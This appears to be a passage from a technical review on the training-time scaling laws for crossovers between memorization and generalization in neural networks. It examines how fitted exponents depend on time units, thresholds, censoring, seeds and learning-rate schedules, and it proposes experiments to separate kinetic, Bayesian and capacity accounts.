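In the Bayesian fits, a network that learns everything s times as fast should have the same β and a γ larger by a factor of s^(1−α), so the confounder need not make β fall. But Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feedforward layers, which may speed up one strategy more than the other. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted longer when they applied weight decay to the feedforward layers alone, but not when they applied it to the attention layers alone, which suggests that the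 feedforward layers matter more for memorizing. If widening these layers speeds up memorization, a model with a single γ for both strategies might fit that kinetic effect as a smaller complexity penalty.

Correcting the times afterward is not straightforward either, because when Marion and Wu multiplied training time by the learning rate, the curves for different rates did not line up. At high rates, raising the rate further sped up training less than proportionally. Their highest rate was close to the point where training breaks down, and wide networks reach that point at lower rates than narrow ones. At a fixed learning rate, the widest networks may therefore gain less speed than their width suggests, which could contribute to the flattening that Yan and colleagues saw.

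A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each width. Favero and colleagues tuned it separately for each optimizer, comparing Adam with plain gradient descent at the highest rate at which each trained reliably. They also tried two scalings of the initial weights, one that keeps the internal features nearly fixed and one that lets them change. Memorization times were consistent with the same law under both scalings. All of these networks had 8,192 hidden units, so the experiment supports the law for dataset size but doesn't test the effect of width.

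## Whether fitted exponents can tell the accounts apart

The published laws have exponents between about −2 and 1, and some have no fixed exponent. They disagree less than these numbers suggest, because most of them describe the timing of different events.

| Study | Event timed | Variable and range | Clock | Form | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Feedforward network alone stores K pairs | K, 500 to 50,000 | Steps | K^0.7 | Kinetic |
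| Gibson and colleagues | From onset of generalizing to takeover by memorizing | K, between about 94 and 7,000 | Steps | (7,000 − K)^−2 plus an offset | Capacity |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Relative distance reaches 0.5 | K, up to 512 | Steps, with a falling learning rate | Faster than linear | Bayesian |
| Raventós and colleagues | Turning point | K, up to 1,024 | Steps | K^0.47 | – |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | First copies of training images | n, 128 to 32,768 | Steps | n | Kinetic, with a capacity limit at large n |
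| Bonnaire and colleagues | First copies of training images | W, 16 to 64 | Steps | 1/W | Kinetic |
| Song and Ye | 99% accuracy on unseen problems | p, 97 to 139 | Epochs | p^−0.45 | Kinetic |
| Song and Ye | 99% accuracy on random labels | f, 0.22 to 0.51 | Epochs | e^(15.5f) | Kinetic, with speed set by capacity |
| Kataria | 95% accuracy on unseen problems | D, 0.3 to 0.97 | Full-batch steps | D^−2.04 | – |
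| Kataria | 95% accuracy on unseen problems | W, 128 to 512 | Full-batch steps | W^−0.27 | – |

Several of these laws could hold in the same network. A transformer could need a time proportional to K^0.7 to store its tasks when nothing competes with memorization, reach its turning point after a time proportional to K^0.47, and still never switch to memorizing when there are more than 7,000 tasks. In grokking, the generalizing strategy comes after the memorizing one, so more data makes the crossover happen earlier and the data exponent is negative.

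Only two of the groups measure how the time of the same kind of switch, from generalizing to memorizing, depends on K. Wurgaft and colleagues find that the time grows faster than linearly, while Gibson and colleagues find an interval that grows without limit near 7,000 chains. Their tasks differ, so both may be right. Whether measurements on a single network could tell the two laws apart depends largely on which values of K the researchers choose.

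### A divergence that looks linear

The divergence that Gibson and colleagues fitted, without its offset and scaled to 1 at K = 1,000, gives an interval of (6,000/(7,000 − K))². The table compares this interval with two simple power laws.

| K | Divergence | Linear law | Quadratic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.44 | 2 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
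| 6,500 | 144 | 6.5 | 42 |

The divergence matches the linear law again at K = 4,000 and the quadratic law at K = 6,000. A fit to only K = 1,000 and K = 4,000 would give an exponent of exactly 1.

The local slope shows where the laws separate. The log of the interval is a constant minus 2 · log(7,000 − K). If K rises by a small amount dK, this log rises by 2 · dK/(7,000 − K), while log K rises by dK/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

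local slope = 2K/(7,000 − K).

On log-log axes, the divergence has a slope of 1 at K = 2,333 and 12 at K = 6,000, whereas a linear law has a slope of 1 everywhere. Between K = 1,000 and K = 4,000, the two curves differ by at most a factor of 1.41. Fitting a straight line to the logs of the divergence at K = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 gives a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.93, so a good fit in this range is weak evidence for the form of the law.

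The curves also differ below K = 1,000. At K = 100, the divergence gives 0.76 times the value at K = 1,000, and the linear law gives 0.1 times. But an added offset, which the fit of Gibson and colleagues includes, can flatten either curve there, so the most useful range is K = 5,000 to 6,500. If the interval lasted 20,000 steps at K = 1,000, the divergence would give 180,000 steps at K = 5,000 and 720,000 at K = 6,000, while the linear law would give 100,000 and 120,000. Runs of a million steps would be long enough to distinguish the two.

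The common practice of doubling K from one run to the next skips this range. The divergence gives an average slope of 1.04 over K = 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and at the next value, 8,192, the network never switches. The results would look like a linear law that suddenly stops, and a reader could easily attribute the missing switch to training runs that were too short.

K_max is also hard to predict. The fraction of memorized chains suggests about 5,000 instead of 7,000, which would make the slope 8 already at K = 4,000. The exponent of the divergence is uncertain too. With an exponent of 3 and a K_max of 8,000, the curve stays within 20% of the original between K = 1,000 and K = 6,000 once its height is adjusted. Medians of four seeds could easily be too noisy to show that difference. The fitted value of 2 is therefore weak evidence for any theory that predicts it, although the steep rise itself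 is much harder to mistake for a power law.

### What the Bayesian formula can match

The Bayesian crossover formula sets the time at which the evidence for memorizing outweighs its greater complexity. Solving it for the loss gap gives

Δℓ = ΔC/(γ · t*^(1−α)).

For any measured curve of crossover times, some curve of loss gaps makes the formula fit perfectly. Suppose α is 0.5 and the complexity gap grows as K^0.2. The next table shows the loss gaps that would reproduce the linear law and the divergence, all relative to K = 1,000.

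| K | Complexity gap | Loss gap for the linear law | Loss gap for the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 6,000 | 1.43 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Both sets of loss gaps shrink steadily, as the theory requires. If the loss gap is a free parameter, crossover times alone cannot show that the formula is wrong.

Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the gap from the two ideal predictors, so it is not a free parameter. They suggest that the crossover time could approach infinity when the predictors become nearly identical. A rough calculation shows that this would not explain a divergence at 7,000 Markov chains. Over a sequence of 256 states, not knowing the chain adds about 50 nats (natural-log units) to the generalizing predictor's loss. As with urns, the memorizing predictor's extra loss is at most log K, which is 6.9 nats at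 K = 1,000 and 8.7 at K = 6,000. The ideal loss gap therefore shrinks from about 43 nats to 41, a fall of 4%, but the divergence in the table requires a fall of 76%.

The complexity gap can't explain the difference, because it grows smoothly with K. So if crossover times in these networks diverge, they depend on the gap the network can achieve, which may be much smaller than the ideal one.

Researchers could measure the achieved gap without timing any crossover by forcing the second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, which prevents an induction head from forming, and training the network until its loss stops falling. The achieved gap is the generalizing predictor's loss minus this final loss. Gibson and colleagues mapped the same difference for their stripped-down memorizing circuit, so the measurement should be feasible. The task vector would need fewer than 100 entries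 so that the circuit could not learn to generalize instead.

The formula assumes that the loss falls toward its final value as A/t^α, so α should also be measurable from an ordinary training curve, without the crossover data. Measured crossovers at two values of K would then fix β and γ, and the formula would predict every other crossover without further fitting. If the α from the training curve differed clearly from the α that best fits the network's behavior, the formula might still describe the data, but its explanation in terms of evidence would be in doubt.

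Knowing the achieved gap could help separate the Bayesian account from the capacity account. In the simple calculation for a capacity limit, the crossover time is proportional to the achieved gap to the power −1/α. In the Bayesian formula, the power is −1/(1 − α), and the complexity gap adds further growth with K. Both powers are −2 when α = 0.5, but when α = 0.3 they are −3.3 and −1.4, which a careful experiment could distinguish.

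### Steps, epochs and operations

Measuring time in training steps instead of epochs can reverse the sign of an exponent. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports generalization time in epochs for division modulo p, with half of the p(p − 1) problems used for training. The batch size was 512 throughout, so an epoch takes more steps when p is larger. The values below follow from the fitted exponent of −0.45 for a network of fixed size.

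| p | Training problems | Steps per epoch | Epochs to generalize, relative to p = 97 | Steps to generalize, relative to p = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 4,656 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 113 | 6,328 | 13 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 19 | 0.85 | 1.62 |

Networks learn the rule in 15% fewer epochs at p = 139 than at p = 97, but they take 62% more steps. The number of problems grows almost as p², so converting epochs to steps would raise the exponent of p from −0.45 to about 1.55. Over this narrow range, the exponent is 1.33 instead, because the last batch of each epoch is only partly full but still counts as a step.

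The width exponent also depends on how training time is measured. In Kataria's networks, doubling the width W cuts the number of steps to grok by a sixth, but each step takes roughly four times as many arithmetic operations. The total number of operations therefore grows as W^1.73, or 3.3 times per doubling. The data exponent changes too, because a full-batch step processes more examples when the data fraction D is larger. It is about −1 when time is counted in examples processed, instead of −2 in steps.

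Measuring training time in passes over the data instead of steps can even make a single power law appear to bend. Bonnaire and colleagues used full batches for training sets of up to 512 images, so the number of passes before copying starts grows in proportion to n up to 512 and is constant beyond it. Someone who saw only the number of passes might wrongly conclude that the mechanism changes at 512 images.

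The right measure of training time depends on the purpose. Steps suit theories about how the weights change, while operations suit questions about how much compute training takes. Studies need to report the batch size and the number of examples so that readers can convert between measures when comparing exponents.

### Thresholds and offsets

The choice of threshold would not affect an exponent if every training curve had the same shape and larger K only stretched it in time. The Bayesian model implies that the shape changes. In that model, the log odds in favor of memorizing reach a value x at

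t = [(ΔC + x)/(γ · Δℓ)]^(1/(1−α)).

The usual crossover is at x = 0, where each predictor has a weight of one half. The memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.1 at x = −2.2 and 0.9 at x = 2.2. Suppose α is 0.5, the loss gap is constant, and the complexity gap rises from 5 to 20 as K rises from 100 to 1,600.

| Weight that marks the crossover | Growth in crossover time | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
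| 0.1 | 40 times | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 times | 0.81 |

The same runs could support a claim of faster-than-linear or slower-than-linear growth, depending on the threshold. The threshold matters most when the complexity gap is small, because a change of 2.2 is then a large part of the total.

This complicates the comparison between the two groups that timed the switch to memorizing, because Gibson and colleagues date it by training loss instead of by a relative distance of 0.5. If a network's output were an exact mixture of the two predictors, any weight on the memorizing one would lower the training loss, so the loss criterion would act like a threshold close to zero. Real networks predict slightly worse than an exact mixture, which hides the first small gains. Even so, the criterion could account for part of the steeper growth in the Markov-chain data. Applying both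 criteria to the same runs would show how much.

In grokking, the transition is sharper and the threshold matters less. Raising the accuracy threshold from 85% to 99% changes Kataria's data exponent only slightly, altering the predicted ratio of times over the tested range of data fractions by a factor of 1.4. The width exponent shrinks in magnitude by about a third, from −0.28 to −0.19. Some of this change arises because fewer runs reached the higher threshold (287, compared with 301).

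The point where two measured times cross also depends on the accuracy thresholds used to measure them. When every threshold was set to 99%, grokking in Song and Ye's networks began at a parameter count 51% below the crossing, compared with 32% under the original thresholds. The rank correlation across primes barely changed, falling to 0.967. The choice of threshold can therefore affect the predicted value much more than the order of the cases.

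An offset distorts the slope differently. If the measured time is a constant plus a part that grows as K^a, the local slope equals a times the growing part's share of the total. The slope rises toward a as K increases but never exceeds it. For example, if a is 1 and the two parts are equal at K = 1,000, the slope is 0.5 at that point, 0.8 at K = 4,000 and 0.86 at K = 6,000. An offset could therefore make a curve bend upward at low K, but a slope that keeps rising to 5 or 10 would need another explanation.

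Adding an offset to the divergence reduces its relative rise but doesn't remove it. If the offset equals the diverging part at K = 1,000, the total grows 18.5-fold from K = 1,000 to K = 6,000, instead of 36-fold. That is still about three times the growth a linear law would give.

### Runs that end too soon

Censoring tends to hide steep growth because it removes the slowest runs. Suppose training stops after 200,000 steps and the typical crossover time is 100 steps per task. Suppose also that, of the three runs at each K, one takes the typical time, one takes half as long and one takes twice as long.

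| K | Crossover times (thousands of steps) | Geometric mean of finished runs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25, 50, 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50, 100, 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 100, 200, over 200 | 141 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 200, over 200, over 200 | 200 | Over 200 |

The true exponent is 1, but a line fitted to the means of the finished runs has a slope of only 0.65. The medians give the correct slope up to K = 2,000 and a lower bound at K = 4,000. The median can be computed as long as fewer than half of the runs are unfinished, so it is a safer summary than the mean of the finished runs. When half or more are unfinished, estimating the median requires longer runs or a statistical model.

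Survival models, which describe the time until an event, can use the unfinished runs. A finished run contributes the probability of a crossover at the observed time, and an unfinished run contributes the probability of a crossover after the training limit. When Kataria's survival model predicted which of two runs would grok first, it was right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model still assumes that the crossover will eventually happen, so near a capacity limit it would also need to allow for runs that never switch.

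Censoring can also remove whole configurations from a fit. In Song and Ye's law for memorization, only 3 of the 70 contributing combinations of prime and width had both finished and unfinished runs, so the missing runs mostly determined where the curve ended and had little direct effect on the averages within it. In the law for generalization, 57 of 326 combinations were mixed, so leaving slow runs out of the averages is more likely to have affected the exponent.

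### Few seeds near a boundary

Random variation between runs limits how precisely a local slope can be measured. If single runs vary by 20%, the slope between K and 2K has a standard error of about 0.4 with one run at each value and about 0.2 with four. Over a hundredfold range, one run at each end gives a standard error of 0.06. Measuring a slope over a short range therefore requires many seeds. This makes a divergence hard to detect, because the informative range near K_max is short.

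Variation is usually larger near a boundary. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found a median standard deviation of 8% of the mean. The paper gives 18% as the largest value, for a configuration near the limit of grokking, but its table lists 68% for a configuration in which one of the five runs failed to grok.

A criterion that requires every run to agree becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. If each run has a 90% chance of showing a delay, five runs will all show one 59% of the time, and ten runs only 35% of the time. Song and Ye used such a criterion, and using the same five seeds everywhere instead of ten would have changed the classification of only 76 of 1,736 combinations (4%). But such changes are most likely near the edge of the grokking region, where they affect the estimated boundary.

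### Learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule can change an exponent, as the 1/√t schedule in the urn experiment may have done. More generally, if progress toward memorizing depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, a rate that falls as t^(−r), with r below 1, changes the exponent from a to a/(1 − r).

On the same assumption, a schedule that falls to zero can produce an apparent K_max. Suppose a network trained at a constant rate needs 100 steps per task to switch. If the rate instead falls linearly from the same starting value to zero over a million steps, the rates sum to half of what a constant rate would give, or the equivalent of 500,000 steps. The network can then switch with at most 5,000 tasks. Just below that number, the crossover time rises very steeply, as it would near a capacity limit.

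In this example, doubling the length of the schedule doubles the apparent limit but would not change a true capacity limit, so the two are easy to tell apart. However, the sum of the learning rates is only an approximate measure of training time, since Marion and Wu found that it did not line up the curves of their diffusion models. A safer approach is to repeat the sweep with several schedules, including a constant learning rate, and check whether K_max and the local slopes stay the same.

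### A design that could separate the accounts

The first requirement is a wide range of K. In the Markov-chain network of Gibson and colleagues, a crossover can occur only between about K = 94 and K = 7,000, which is less than two orders of magnitude. A larger decoder should raise the upper boundary, K_max, and a shorter context should reduce the lower one if Nguyen and Reddy's threshold law also holds for the new task. With a range of three or four orders of magnitude, researchers could measure a power law far below K_max and still see the slope rise near K_max.

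The values of K should be spaced by a constant factor at low K, and more closely as the local slope increases. A coarse first sweep would show roughly where that happens. Time limits also need to increase with K, because a single limit would cut off the most informative runs.

The next step is to fit the rival forms to the same runs: a power law and a divergence, each with and without an offset, and the Bayesian formula with a measured loss gap. A form with more free parameters will nearly always fit at least as well, so R² is a poor way to choose between them. Predicting new points is a better test, especially at values of K above those used in the fit, where the forms differ most. Favero and colleagues did this for dataset size when they predicted the memorization time for a set eight times as large as any in their fit.

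Kataria cross-validated the law by leaving out all runs at one value of a setting, fitting the law to the other runs and predicting the missing ones. Depending on the setting, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. An error of a factor of 1.4 would hide the difference between the linear law and the divergence for K between 1,000 and 4,000, but not the sixfold difference at K = 6,000.

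Even a perfectly measured curve could fit more than one account, so interventions are the stronger test. Gibson and colleagues showed that such interventions are possible at the lower boundary by changing circuit speed. The same approach could work for the later crossover if researchers first fitted each account's parameters on unaltered networks and then held them fixed. Otherwise, they could refit an account to match any shift.

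| Change | Kinetic account | Bayesian account | Capacity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only the memorizing circuit | Crossover later at every K | No change | Crossover later, same K_max |
| Slow only the generalizing circuit | Onset later, lower boundary higher | No change | Same K_max |
| Slow all learning equally | All times longer by the same factor | Crossover later by the same factor at every K | Crossover later, same K_max |
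| Enlarge the decoder but keep its learning speed the same | No change | Earlier at every K, if β falls | Higher K_max, with the largest effect near the old one |
| Use tasks that compress better, with the same K | Earlier only if they are also faster to learn | Earlier | Higher K_max, if the network can exploit the shared structure |

Slowing only the memorizing circuit is the most useful test of the Bayesian account, because it leaves the data, the architecture and the ideal predictors unchanged. If this delayed the crossover a lot, the two gaps alone could not determine when it happens. The delay would not rule out the capacity account, which is tested by whether K_max moves. Enlarging the decoder tests that account more directly, but researchers would have to adjust the learning rate so that the larger decoder didn't also learn faster.

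In the Markov-chain network, the second feedforward block would be a natural part to slow down, because it decodes the task vector when the network memorizes, whereas the induction head seems to work mainly through the attention layers and the first feedforward block. Researchers would need to check that the change slowed only memorization. They could time memorization at low K, where the network never forms an induction head, and measure when generalization begins with an unlimited supply of chains, where the network cannot memorize.

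AdamW rescales its updates, so reducing all of a weight's gradients to a tenth would barely slow that weight's learning. Lowering the learning rate for the chosen weights would work better. To check their own interventions, Gibson and colleagues used training curves from plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not have this problem.

The urn experiment would be a good place to start. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute its two late crossovers to the learning-rate schedule, but a network near its capacity limit would also switch later than predicted at the largest K. If the schedule is responsible, changing it alone should bring the two points closer to the predicted curve, whereas a capacity limit should keep them late under every schedule unless the network is changed so that it can store more urns.
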